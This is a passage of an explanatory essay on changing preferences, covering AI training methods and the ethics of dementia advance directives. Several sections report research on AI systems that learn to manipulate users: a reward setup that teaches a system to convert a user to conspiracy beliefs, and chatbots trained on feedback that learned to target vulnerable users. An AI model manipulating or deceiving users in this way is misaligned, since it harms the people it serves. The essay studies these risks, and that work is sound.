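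Some later judgments do seem to concern values. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated method to search 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. Severe cases were rare, at fewer than one in a thousand for distorted beliefs. But in a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a thumbs-up more often than average. In about 50 cases, users sent personal messages that Claude had drafted, and many regretted it at once, with comments such as "it wasn't me".

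But regret is an incomplete check. Sharma and colleagues could detect it only if the user came back and mentioned it in the same conversation. They also found about 50 cases in which users had come to believe conspiracy theories or other distortions that Claude had endorsed, and most of these users still believed them. Someone with a false belief may still approve of the conversation that produced it.

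People also do not always come to regret what they do with a chatbot. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people whose chatbot personalised its replies reported no more regret about what they had shared or decided than people with an ordinary one. Their ratings of how appropriate the replies were also stayed level across sessions. But the researchers compared chatbots and did not ask people to reconsider the same replies later.

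Waiting also gives a system time to influence the later judgment, and even a short conversation can do this. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), researchers assigned people to talk about their feelings for five minutes with either an AI or a human stranger. Of those assigned to the AI, 70% chose an AI for their next such conversation, a significantly higher share than among those assigned to a person.

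## Training AI on preferences that change

Collecting judgments for longer does not solve the problem, because a longer record is more likely to contain answers from before and after a change of mind. Suppose a woman picks a ventilator over comfort care 90% of the time before an illness and 10% of the time after it. If the record has the same number of answers from each period, she has picked the ventilator 50% of the time overall. In a Bradley–Terry model, her earlier answers fit a score gap of about 2.2 in favour of the ventilator, her later answers fit an equal gap against it, and all her answers together fit a gap of zero. The model therefore treats her as indifferent, even though she had a strong preference in both periods.

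More answers in the same proportions would only make the estimate of zero more precise, without showing what caused it. The same 50% split could come from a woman who changed her mind, a woman who was indifferent, or two equal groups of raters who firmly disagreed. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, point out that training methods that ignore dates treat a change of preference as errors in the data.

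### Cycles that no score can fit

Changing preferences can also form a cycle. The patient with three moods picks home over a ward, a ward over intensive care, and intensive care over home, each on two days in three. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, use the same pattern, with three equal groups of people in place of the three moods. They prove that, if no pair is tied, scores can rank every majority choice above the option it beats only if the majority preferences contain no cycle. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to this patient's choices gives all three options the same score, so it predicts an even split for every pair, although the real split is two to one.

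In a simulation by Liu and colleagues, about 6% of the possible ways to divide people among the six rankings of three options led to a cycle. They also prove that, with three or more raters, at least one cycle becomes almost certain as the number of possible answers grows. This is less damaging to reward models than it sounds, because the proof assumes that raters draw their rankings at random and that no answer is overwhelmingly more popular than the others. A single cycle among thousands of answers also counts, so a reward model that misjudged only three nearly equal answers would fail the test.

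*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that avoids the difficulty because it does not use scores. It trains a model that takes two answers to the same prompt and estimates the probability that a person prefers one to the other. This model can represent all three of the patient's two-to-one majorities, as well as the choices of the patient torn between ventilation and comfort care, which no set of scores could fit.

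Without scores, training needs a different goal. Munos and colleagues look for a policy (a way of choosing answers) that does as well as possible against its toughest rival:

best policy = the π that maximises min over π′ of P(π preferred to π′)

For the patient with three moods, a policy of always choosing home would lose to intensive care two times in three. A policy that picks each option a third of the time ties with every other policy. Against always choosing home, for example, it wins (1/2 + 1/3 + 2/3) / 3 = 1/2 of the comparisons.

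Munos and colleagues regard such a mixture as a benefit when people disagree. In one of their examples, three groups each hold one firm preference, and together these preferences form a cycle. If the groups make up 32%, 34% and 34% of the population, a system that maximises a Bradley–Terry score always gives the same answer, but it would always give a different one if the first group became slightly larger than the others. The Nash solution gives the three answers 34%, 34% and 32% of the time, and these shares would barely change.

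Developers who use the Nash solution give up a score that can indicate how much better one answer is than another. The solution guarantees only that no rival does better on average. It may also be a lottery, which is reasonable for a chatbot suggesting films to thousands of people but not for a doctor deciding where to treat one patient. The patient with three moods has a clear favourite every day, and a lottery would match it only one day in three.

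The torn patient presents a different problem, because any mixture of comfort care and ventilation with the extra week is equally good by this standard. Developers normally add a penalty for moving away from the model they started with, and Munos and colleagues prove that this leaves only one solution. But the starting model's tendencies would largely determine the choice between the two treatments, although the patient has expressed no preference between them.

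Direct comparison doesn't help with pooling either, because the woman who turned against the ventilator would still appear in the data as someone who picks it half the time.

### A reward function that the system can change

In the methods so far, developers treat people's preferences as something the AI system can learn but not affect. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop this assumption. Their model has five parts:

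- the possible states of the world
- the person's possible cognitive states, which include any preferences, beliefs and emotions that affect how they evaluate things
- the actions open to the AI system
- the probability of each next state of the world and of the person, given the current ones and the system's action
- a reward function for each cognitive state, which scores every action in every situation

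Standard reinforcement learning has only one reward function. When a person's preferences can change, the same event can have several scores, because the person can judge it from each state of mind, including ones they are not in when it happens. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have.

Their main example is Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy content or do nothing. The content turns him into a conspiracy theorist by the next step. If the system does nothing, he returns to his original view. Each version of Bob scores the two actions as follows:

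| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy content |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bob's original view | +10 | −100 |
| Bob's view as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | +100 |

The original Bob never wants to see the content, even when he would believe it, while the converted Bob always wants to see it. No policy is best for both, so the situation is normatively ambiguous.

Suppose the developers score each step by Bob's view at that moment. Five steps of conspiracy content earn −100 + 4 × 100 = 300, because Bob hates the first and welcomes the other four. Doing nothing for five steps earns 5 × 10 = 50. A system trained to maximise the total will learn to convert Bob, even though nobody designed it to spread conspiracy theories.

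If the developers instead score every step by Bob's initial view, the content earns −500 and the system leaves him alone. But they may first ask Bob what he wants when he is already a conspiracy theorist, in which case five steps of content earn +500. If Bob later started to have doubts, the highest-scoring policy would be to convert him back. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Retraining the system periodically may not undo it, because the converted Bob would give the same answers every time the developers asked.

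No fixed penalty for the first dose protects the original Bob over every period. His score of −100 is arguably too mild for something he finds so repellent. If he scored the dose below −350, converting him would no longer give the higher total over five steps, but over ten steps he would have to score it below −800. If Bob chose a larger penalty to block his own conversion, the converted Bob could inflate his own scores in reply, as Carroll and colleagues point out. Adding up the scores assumes that both versions of Bob use the same scale, and nothing in the example guarantees that.

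The influence looks much better in a second story with the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and she doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once she has exercised, she is full of energy and wants the trainer to nudge her, even on days when she will resent it. Many people who want the system to leave Bob alone would want the trainer to nudge Diana. Since the mathematics is identical, no formula that uses only these scores can give both answers.

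### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ in whose view they use to score the system's actions. The last column shows the best policy over several steps when Bob starts with his original view.

| Objective | View that scores the actions | Effect on Bob |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real-time reward | The one the person holds at each step | Converts him |
| Final reward | The one they hold at the end | Converts him |
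| Initial reward | The one they hold at the start | Leaves him alone |
| Natural shifts reward | The one they would have held at each step without the system | Leaves him alone |
| Constrained real-time reward | The one they hold at each step, but the system may not alter how their views develop | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic reward | The one they hold now, looking only one step ahead | Leaves him alone |
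| Privileged reward | One that the designers consider correct | Depends on the designers' choice |
| ParetoUD | Every view they could come to hold, with none rating the result worse than inaction | Leaves him alone |

Final reward is based on the idea that people judge better in hindsight, as when a chatbot user discovers that a recipe doesn't work. But it also rewards a system for changing the preferences people will later judge by. It favours converting Bob even in a single step, because the converted Bob gives the content a reward of 100, while the original Bob gives being left alone only 10.

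Five of the objectives protect Bob, but they go wrong in other cases. Derek, a character adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit's work, longs to be a poet even if it makes him unhappy. He would never start on his own, but his AI assistant could motivate him. Once he is a poet, he hates it and scores every further step −10. If his initial view is the standard, the assistant should push him into poetry and keep him there. Natural shifts reward leads to the same result, because he would have kept his ambition without the assistant. So even an objective that ignores every later view can give a system reason to change a person's initial view.

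Looking only one step ahead fails with clickbait, because people enjoy it at first but then trust later recommendations less. This approach also keeps Bob a conspiracy theorist if he already is one. Privileging one view works well if the designers choose the right one, but the cases of Diana and Bob show how hard it is to write a general rule for choosing.

The remaining two objectives are safer but can leave the system with almost nothing to do. Constrained real-time reward rules out all influence, including the kind people want from a teacher or therapist. ParetoUD allows influence if every version of the person rates the policy at least as highly as doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, it selects one that cannot be improved for any version without making it worse for another. Diana's trainer would never nudge her, because her tired self would rate nudging below doing nothing.

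This veto is especially awkward when a person's view rests on a false belief. A patient might refuse ventilation because she underestimates her chance of returning to her old life, then accept it once a doctor corrects her. If the model counts both views as cognitive states she could be in, her uninformed refusal can block the treatment she would want once informed. Designers could try to separate beliefs from preferences, but Carroll and colleagues doubt that current methods can do this reliably.

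The researchers conclude that each objective either permits influence that people may not want or is too cautious to be practical. Small examples prove that each objective can fail, but they don't show how often it would. The comparison also assumes that the system can do nothing, which is hard to define for a news feed that has to show something. The researchers are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose wishes change without a theory of whose view should count.

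Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, suggest controlling how a system influences preferences as they develop. People should endorse the changes on reflection, and the changes should rest on sound information rather than manipulation. Someone would still have to decide which changes qualify, though this approach makes that choice more explicit.

Carroll and colleagues describe similarities between current training practices and some of the eight objectives. Training recommender systems to maximise clicks over time comes closest to real-time reward, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Training chatbots on raters' comparisons of finished answers is closer to final reward, since an answer can flatter or persuade raters before they judge it. They also note that training on single answers resembles myopic reward.

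### How far ahead the system looks

A shorter planning horizon can remove some of the incentive to influence people. Suppose a system scores each step by Bob's view at that step. Over two steps, showing him conspiracy content scores −100 + 100 = 0, and doing nothing scores 20. Over three steps, the totals are 100 and 30. The system will therefore convert him only if it plans at least three steps ahead.

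More generally, a longer horizon lets a system learn slow kinds of influence, such as gradually changing someone's politics, and gives it more time to make up for the reward it loses at first. Carroll and colleagues prove a version of this for cases with two possible views and no way back to the first. If the system can earn a higher average reward after changing the person than it ever could without doing so, changing them will yield more real-time reward once the horizon is long enough.

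But a longer horizon can also let a system account for delayed harms. A system that plans only one step ahead will choose clickbait, because the loss of trust comes later. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to address this problem. Whether a developer should lengthen or shorten the horizon therefore depends on the kind of influence involved, and neither change removes every incentive to influence users.

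### How much chatbots change people's views

Bob converts completely in one step, which simplifies the arithmetic but is hardly realistic. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained chatbots on ratings from simulated users to test whether ordinary feedback could teach a chatbot to manipulate people. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the chatbots learned to identify and target them, while behaving well with most of the others. The experiment shows that training can reward manipulation, but because language models played the users, it doesn't show how easily real people would be manipulated.

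Experiments show that conversations can change what people say they believe. For *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand recruited 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each described the theory and the evidence for it, then had a short conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against the theory. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was just as large two months later.

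This reverses the example of Bob, and most people would probably approve of it. A converted Bob would not approve if he rated the conversation by the view he held before it. A system that had to satisfy that earlier view could never try to talk him out of it.

Political views seem to revert more readily. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. In the conversations they followed up, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained a month later. Training models to persuade made them as much as 51% more persuasive, and the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make their claims less accurate.

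It is unclear why the effect lasted better in the conspiracy experiment, but it may have been because the chatbot responded to the particular evidence each believer had given. Neither experiment concerned treatment wishes, and a view about a political issue may be easier to shift than a value someone has held for decades. But the British results show why the timing of a rating matters. If 40% of a shift remains after a month, the change measured straight after the conversation is two and a half times as large as the one that lasts.

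Asking people for ratings may also change the ratings they give. One participant in the browser-extension study by Gebreegziabher and colleagues said the repeated questions made them notice how often the chatbot agreed with them, and that they now took its praise less seriously.

### Counting recent answers more, or correcting for mistakes

Some newer training methods allow for preferences that change. Son and colleagues adapt direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. They give each comparison a weight that shrinks with its age:

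weight = γ^age

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1, and the most recent answers have an age of 0. With γ = 0.7, an answer from last month counts 0.7 times as much as one from this month, and an answer from two months ago counts 0.49 times as much.

Other methods assume that the preference stayed the same and some of the answers are wrong. Son and colleagues cite one by Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), which requires developers to know how often errors occur. If a fraction e of answers are accidentally reversed, the correction amounts to

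true share = (observed share − e) / (1 − 2e)

To see how much the choice of method matters, suppose the woman who turned against the ventilator answered the same number of questions each month for 12 months before her illness and 3 months after it. She now picks the ventilator 10% of the time.

| Method | Assumption about her later answers | Estimated share for the ventilator |
| --- | --- | --- |
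| Count all answers equally | They answer the same question as the earlier ones | 74% |
| Count recent answers more (γ = 0.7) | They reflect a change worth following | 37% |
| Correct for 10% random errors | They do not reflect a change | 80% |

The two corrections move the estimate in opposite directions. If her change of mind is lasting, weighting by age brings the estimate closer to the truth, and correcting for errors moves it further away. With γ = 0.5, the estimate would be 20%.

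But her change of mind might not last, like the one Peter Ditto's team found after hospital stays. If so, the higher estimates would be closer to what she will want in a year, and the method that looks more up to date would have followed a temporary dip. Her first 15 months of answers could be identical either way, so developers would need to know why she changed her mind, or wait and ask her again.

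If preferences have not changed, weighting answers by age makes the result more subject to chance. With γ = 0.7, 15 months of answers carry about as much information as five to six months of equally weighted ones. For people whose answers merely fluctuate, a lower γ would make the system follow their latest mood.

Son and colleagues' proof allows preferences to change in any pattern, sudden or gradual, as long as the total drift stays below a known limit. For a simplified class of models, they show that the shortfall in reward shrinks in inverse proportion to the fourth root of the number of answers. Methods for unchanging preferences can achieve the square root. Halving the shortfall therefore takes 16 times as many answers instead of 4 times.

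Their experiments simulated drift. In one, opinions gradually shifted from those of Americans to those of Germans, Japanese or Brazilians over 100 time steps. Weighting each preference by its age predicted current preferences correctly more than 60% of the time, compared with about 55% for ordinary training. Adding the date to each prompt and letting the model learn how much it mattered hardly helped.

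In another experiment, the researchers switched automated judges partway through the data. The advantage of weighting by age reached about 20 points when the switch came late and reversed most of the judgments. When the switch reversed 70% or fewer, the two methods did about equally well. Ignoring change may therefore make little difference if most preferences stay the same, at least when developers only want to predict which of two answers people prefer.

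The same idea can apply within a single conversation. *Overcoming State Inertia* (2025) describes a training method that makes the influence of earlier turns fade, so that a chatbot follows what the user wants now. The assumption is again that later requests replace earlier ones. This makes sense if someone planning a holiday switches from Rome to Lisbon, but not if someone who asked for help with a diet orders a burger an hour later.

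Developers who update a model repeatedly often have the opposite worry, that new training will erase what the model learned before. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of such training, covers methods for preserving older preferences. These methods are based on the assumption that an earlier preference may be a commitment worth keeping, even when newer data conflict with it. The survey describes the task as deciding which values to preserve, which to update, and which to apply only in certain contexts.

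### Tests on real histories

Real records of change are harder to find than simulated ones. In *WASP*, Xie, Liao and colleagues (2026) used Amazon customers' reviews and researchers' abstracts in the order people wrote them. Their system keeps a compact record of each user, updates it as new texts arrive, and uses it to generate the user's next text. They compared this system with a static version.

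The updated version did better on all four measures of similarity to the real text, for both reviews and abstracts. The gains were statistically significant but small. For reviews, one measure of word overlap, which runs from 0 to 1, rose from 0.329 to 0.336. For abstracts, giving the model the user's full history worked better than the updated version on two of the four measures.

It is also unclear how much of the gain came from following changed preferences. A longer history gives a system more examples to learn from, so it would help the system imitate even someone whose taste and style had never changed. A researcher's abstracts may also change because she has started a new project, even if she still likes the same kind of writing. To isolate the effect of changed preferences, a study would have to compare people whose preferences had shifted with people whose preferences had not, using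 the same amount of text from each.

Xie and colleagues also tried waiting for stronger evidence before updating. In this version, the system keeps a running total of how poorly its current picture of the user fits new texts, and updates only when the total passes a threshold. A run of unusual reviews will therefore trigger an update, but a single one may not. This could help separate lasting changes from passing ones, but in their tests it saved computing time without improving the results, and the highest threshold gave slightly worse results.

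The clearest success came in a partly artificial test with film ratings. The researchers changed users' preferences for certain genres themselves, so they knew exactly which preferences had changed. The system followed the revised preferences every time and kept 99.7% of those the update didn't mention. A comparison method followed the revised preferences 33% of the time and kept 90% of the others.

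In the kidney-allocation study, people changed their answers on their own, without being given that information. Keswani and colleagues argue that a model should follow changes that come from reflection but ignore those that come from tiredness or inattention. They add that methods that learn only from people's choices are poorly suited to distinguishing the two.

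## Which wish has authority when earlier and later wishes conflict

Even someone who could always tell a considered change of mind from tiredness would still have to decide which wish to follow. Suppose a woman refused a ventilator at 70 but has said since she was 75 that she would accept one. Her doctors should give her one only if a further principle holds, such as that a person's latest wish replaces earlier ones. Almost everyone accepts that principle for adults with capacity. It is much harder to apply to someone with dementia, who may be unable to weigh the decision but still plainly enjoys or dislikes her life.

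### Margo's directive

The best-known case is Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom Andrew Firlik met as a medical student. Carter (2022), in *Advance Directives*, recounts that Margo painted the same picture every day and read a mystery novel in a seemingly random order. Firlik thought her one of the happiest people he had ever known. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin asked readers to imagine that Margo, while still well, had signed a directive refusing lifesaving treatment if she developed dementia. Suppose she now has pneumonia that antibiotics would probably cure.

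Dworkin thought Margo's doctors should withhold them, and the first of his two arguments is about autonomy. In *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, Dworkin (1986) considers two reasons for respecting choices that seem unwise. On the evidentiary view, we respect them because people usually know their own interests best. Dworkin rejects this because we also let people act against what they think is good for them, as many smokers do. On his own "integrity view", autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives around their own convictions. Margo can no longer do that, so her present wishes lack this kind of authority, which her directive has.

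On the evidentiary view, the finding that healthy people badly misjudge life on dialysis seriously weakens the case for following directives. The finding matters less on the integrity view, though it still matters if a person's conviction rests on that misjudgment.

Dworkin supports his view with the example of a Jehovah's Witness who has signed a refusal of blood transfusions, to apply even if he later begs for one. If he begs while competent, Dworkin says, doctors should give him the blood, even if they know he will regret it tomorrow. But if an accident has temporarily deranged him and he will be appalled by the transfusion when he recovers, Dworkin thinks that giving it would violate his autonomy. His future regret can't be the whole reason, because he could regret the transfusion in either case. Dworkin concludes that a past decision stands until the person changes it while competent.

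The comparison shows only that future regret isn't enough to justify ignoring a plea, which is less than he needs to show. It leaves open the possibility that doctors may ignore a plea only when the person is incompetent and will also regret the treatment later. The deranged man meets both conditions, but Margo will never recover, so she won't regret the antibiotics.

Dworkin's second argument is about Margo's interests. Experiential interests are in having enjoyable experiences and avoiding unpleasant ones. Critical interests are in what a person thinks makes their life a good one, such as a child's success or work finished properly. Dworkin holds that critical interests come first and that they survive even when the person can no longer think about them. Margo's painting serves an experiential interest, while her wish not to end her life with dementia expresses a critical one. On his account,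 following the directive therefore respects her autonomy and is also best for her. He accepts that the same reasoning applies to a patient who pleads to live, and calls such consequences "austere".

### What the present patient has at stake

Rebecca Dresser, also a legal scholar, argued in 1986, before Dworkin wrote about Margo, that doctors can affect only a patient's present and future. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* summarises her argument, it may be unfortunate that a past interest went unfulfilled, but nobody can now remedy that. In her 1995 reply, *Dworkin on Dementia*, she argues that doctors should sometimes disregard directives to hasten death when patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives, which would mean giving Margo her antibiotics.

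This does not mean treating everyone. Dresser (2018), in *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives*, asks families and doctors to consider how each option would affect the patient and reject any that would cause pain or distress. If a patient fought every session of dialysis, there might be a strong case for stopping it, whatever she had once written.

On Dworkin's view, though, satisfying a past interest can still make sense. If a sailor loved his wooden boat, we can preserve it for his sake after he dies. This is a good reason to think old critical interests count for something, but it doesn't show that they outweigh everything else. Margo would die if her directive were followed, whereas the sailor loses nothing when we preserve his boat.

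The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska accepts much of Dworkin's framework but disputes his description of dementia. In *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), she argues that many people with Alzheimer's disease can still have critical interests. She points out that autonomy in Dworkin's sense requires both the ability to hold values and the ability to act on them in a complicated world. A woman may be too confused to plan a visit to her family but still be convinced that family ties matter. Jaworska holds that this conviction has authority and that other people should help the woman act on it.

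Carter lists three features that, for Jaworska, distinguish valuing something from merely wanting it. People think they are right to value it, their sense of self-worth depends on it, and it matters to them regardless of the experiences it gives them. Margo values her painting if she thinks the pictures are worth making, is ashamed of a careless one and wants her family to keep them, but not if she just likes the colours. Firlik's description doesn't show which is true, so Jaworska's argument alone doesn't settle how Margo should be treated. Her doctors could look for these three features, but her happiness alone would not show that she values painting.

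Carter suggests Dworkin could reply that values that appear with dementia may not be genuine, because dementia alters the mind, and we would not hold someone to values they expressed under a powerful hallucinogen. But a drug wears off, and the person can then disown what they said. Carter also doubts that a coherent life story is the right test of a genuine value, since illness and chance disrupt most people's plans. Carter would have doctors consider the patient's current settled dispositions as well as her past decisions, and give Margo the treatment if it is painless.

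Jaworska goes further in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, arguing that even a patient who has lost the capacities of a person can have an interest in staying alive that outweighs her earlier interest in how her life story ends. She thinks a few years of dementia can do only limited damage to a life that had gone well. That seems right for Margo, but someone whose greatest fear was ending life with dementia could reasonably disagree.

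### A prosecution in the Netherlands

In 2016 a Dutch geriatrician ended the life of a 74-year-old woman with severe Alzheimer's disease, based on her advance directive. Wijsbek and Nys (2022), in *On the Authority of Advance Euthanasia Directives for People with Severe Dementia*, call her Mrs Cornel. Her mother had spent twelve years in an institution with dementia. When Mrs Cornel was diagnosed herself in 2012, she wrote that she wanted euthanasia once she could no longer live at home with her husband, while she was still reasonably aware. In 2015 she changed the timing to "when I deem the time is right". Buijsen (2022), in *Mutatis mutandis*, adds that the new version referred to euthanasia "at my request", and that she often told her family she wanted to die, "but not now".

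The patient went into a nursing home in March 2016. She cried a lot, hit and bit the staff, and banged on doors at night looking for her husband. About twenty times a day she told nurses that she wanted to die. But when the doctor asked her, on three occasions, whether to help her die, she never said yes, and once she answered that this would be going too far.

The doctor consulted two independent physicians, the care team and the family, and all agreed that Mrs Cornel was suffering unbearably. On the day, the doctor put a sedative in her coffee without telling her. Mrs Cornel half rose during the injection, and her family held her while the doctor gave the rest.

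The review committee that examines every reported euthanasia found against the doctor. It thought the two versions of the directive contradicted each other and that she should have erred on the side of caution. A disciplinary board reprimanded her, and a higher board reduced the reprimand to a warning. Prosecutors then charged her with ending a life on request and, alternatively, with murder. It was the first such prosecution since the euthanasia law took effect in 2002. A court in The Hague acquitted her in 2019.

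The procurator general took the case to the Supreme Court to clarify the law, a procedure that could have no further consequences for the doctor (Asscher and van de Vathorst, 2020, *Supreme Court rules on the first prosecution of a Dutch doctor*). In April 2020 the Court upheld the acquittal and set aside the disciplinary warning. According to the Dutch Supreme Court's *Physician permitted to grant a written request for euthanasia* (2020), a doctor may act on a written request from a patient with advanced dementia if the request specifically covers that situation and the patient is suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement. Doctors may interpret the wording using other evidence of what the patient meant. The patient's present behaviour can still rule out euthanasia if it shows that her condition is not the one she described.

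The ruling is narrower than Dworkin's theory, because it would not allow a doctor to end the life of a contented Margo, who isn't suffering, however clear her directive. Wijsbek and Nys argue that no such conflict arose for Mrs Cornel, because her directive and her present suffering both supported euthanasia. Her answers to the doctor make this less certain. She asked for euthanasia twenty times a day, but if she was too confused to refuse it, she was also too confused to request it, so what she said is better evidence of how she felt than of what she had decided.

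Buijsen criticises the Court for relying on parliamentary papers about twenty years old and ignoring the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the rights to life and private life. He argues that the Court failed to justify the outcome, not that the outcome was necessarily wrong.

Such cases remain rare. *No (true) right to die* reports that in 2022 Dutch doctors performed euthanasia on six people with advanced dementia because of a directive, and on 282 people with dementia who could still ask for it. For *Euthanasia in advanced dementia* (Coers, Ronde and colleagues, 2026), researchers interviewed people involved in 14 requests based on directives, seven of which ended in euthanasia. Doctors usually wanted the patient's present expressions and visible suffering to agree with the directive. One man's wife described falls and nights of anguished shouting, but she recalled that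 a doctor who had turned down the request said, "But he still dances". The interviews took place in 2020, around the time of the ruling, so they can't show how the ruling has changed practice.

### Weighing past, present and future wishes

Outside dementia, the simplest policy is to follow whatever the person prefers now. She has to live with the decision, and following her present wish spares others from judging whether her earlier or later wish is wiser. But this policy would also let a brief dip in her wish for treatment after a hospital stay settle the decision, and people don't always want their present preference followed. In a British survey that Tania Gergel and colleagues published in 2021, 82% of 565 people with bipolar disorder supported directives that would let doctors treat them during a future episode even if they objected at the time. Present preference is also a poor guide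 when the person or system meant to follow it can change it, as in the story of Bob and the conspiracy content.

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) offers a way to decide which past desires still count. Some desires are conditional on their own persistence, as a desire to swim this evening usually depends on still feeling like it then. The philosopher Richard Brandt imagined a six-year-old who wants to spend his fiftieth birthday riding a roller coaster, and few people would think the adult has any reason to do so. Other desires, such as a parent's wish for a child to be safe, do not depend on whether the person will still have them.

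A directive for dementia is usually meant to be of the second kind. Mrs Cornel's form contained a clause accepting that a doctor might act on it even though she "might have changed [her] mind". The clause answers the objection that she had failed to consider changing her mind, but it can't show that she had the right to bind herself.

Parfit also doubted that personal identity matters in itself. He thought psychological connection matters instead, such as memory and shared intentions, and that it comes in degrees. This could give Margo's directive less authority, because she remembers little of the woman who signed it. Dworkin concedes that many of his conclusions would fail if dementia destroyed identity. Wijsbek and Nys reply that we are human beings before we become persons and may remain human beings after we stop being persons. Mrs Cornel's family worried about what had happened to her,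 and did not think a stranger had taken her place.

Weak connections can also favour the earlier wish. Parfit imagines a young Russian who will inherit land and wants to give it to the peasants. He signs a document that will give it away and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent, and he makes her promise not to consent if his ideals fade. Years later he asks her to revoke it. If he has become almost another person, she might think he can't release her from a promise she made to the man she married.

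In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew proposes a compromise in which a person chooses by a weighted average of the utilities of their past, present and future selves. His theory is for people making their own decisions, but a surrogate could try the same calculation. Suppose that, compared with dying of the pneumonia, surviving it has a utility of −8 for Margo's earlier self, +5 for her present self and +4 for her self a year from now.

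| Weights (earlier, present, future) | Weighted average | Treat? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | +0.33 | Yes |
| 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | −1.75 | No |
| 1/2, 1/2, 0 | −1.5 | No |
| 1/5, 2/5, 2/5 | +2.0 | Yes |

The result depends on the weights, and Pettigrew leaves people considerable freedom in choosing them. The third row leaves out next year's Margo because she will exist only if the doctors treat her. Counting her preferences favours the option that brings her into existence, but ignoring them would give no weight to the life at stake. The scales matter as much as the weights. If the earlier Margo used smaller numbers for equally strong feelings, so that her −8 should be −16, the average in the first row would fall to −2.33. Averaging is useful because it makes these judgments explicit, but people still have to choose the weights and scales.

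### What the person would want on reflection

Another approach is to follow what the person would want if they were fully informed and thinking clearly. In Peter Railton's 1986 version, what is good for someone is what they would want their actual self to want if they were fully informed and rational. This approach handles simple mistakes well, such as a patient refusing a ventilator because they underestimate their chance of recovery.

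The legal standard of substituted judgment similarly asks a surrogate to reconstruct what the patient would choose in the present circumstances if she had capacity. For Margo, this is ambiguous. If her old self returned for an hour with her old values, she would probably repeat the directive. An adviser who could also feel how much Margo enjoys her days, and who was choosing for her as she is now, might advise treating her. Dworkin himself distinguishes such reconstructions from an actual past decision. He argues that autonomy lets people shape their own lives but doesn't entitle others to complete those lives in whatever way seems most fitting.

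David Sobel and Connie Rosati developed a deeper objection in the 1990s, that there may be no single informed self. To compare two lives fully, a person would need to know what each is like to live, and learning about one can change how they respond to the other. A patient who spends a month with contented ventilator users, and then a month with families who regret the treatment, might accept it. If she spent the same two months in reverse order, she might refuse it, even though she would have the same information.

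The objection matters only when reasonable routes lead to different answers. In that case, her values leave the choice open, as they do for the patient whose several utility functions disagree. Her actual decision, or her choice of someone to decide for her, would then matter more than any hypothetical decision.

### Experiences that nobody can value beforehand

L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that even an ideally careful person can't make some choices by calculating expected utility. Some experiences teach people what something is like, which they could not have learned any other way, and also change what they care about. Her main example is having a child. Before becoming parents, people can't know what it will be like for them, so they can't assign it a value. They also can't assume that they will later judge it by their present preferences. Paul suggests that they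 can choose based on whether they want to discover who they will become.

Wijsbek and Nys report that Emily Walsh has applied the idea to dementia, arguing that people who sign directives don't know what living with dementia will be like and may come to enjoy things they now find worthless. Wijsbek and Nys reply that we can talk to people with mild dementia, watch how people with severe dementia behave, and allow for how we differ from them. Mrs Cornel had watched her mother, and her own forecast proved largely right.

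Paul would be right to answer that none of this tells people what the experience will be like for them, but they may not need to know that to choose. A person can estimate how likely they are to be glad of something without being able to imagine it. In a 2009 experiment, Daniel Gilbert and colleagues asked women to predict how much they would enjoy a short date with a man. The women predicted more accurately when told how much another woman had enjoyed meeting him than when shown his profile and photograph. Someone considering dialysis might likewise do better to trust patients' mood ratings than their own imagination.

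Testimony helps less when people disagree about values. The philosopher Govert den Hartogh, whom Wijsbek and Nys quote, says that for him the prospect of happily watching the Teletubbies would be the culmination of the horror of dementia. Telling him that most patients are content would not answer his objection, because he already assumes he might be content too.

### Contentment after a loss

People who adapt to a loss may also have lowered their standards, which would make their testimony misleading. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster described adaptive preferences, in which people unconsciously stop wanting what they cannot have, like the fox who decides that the grapes it can't reach are sour. Amartya Sen cited a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, but only 2.5% of the widows did, although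 widows were a particularly deprived group. Sen argued that the widows had learned to expect very little.

But contentment can also come from discovery. A man who starts using a wheelchair may find that he cared less about walking than about getting around, or develop interests he would never have tried. Elizabeth Barnes has argued that it is unfair to dismiss disabled people's satisfaction as adaptive just because others think disability must be bad. Doing so assumes that disability is bad, when their testimony is supposed to be evidence about whether it is.

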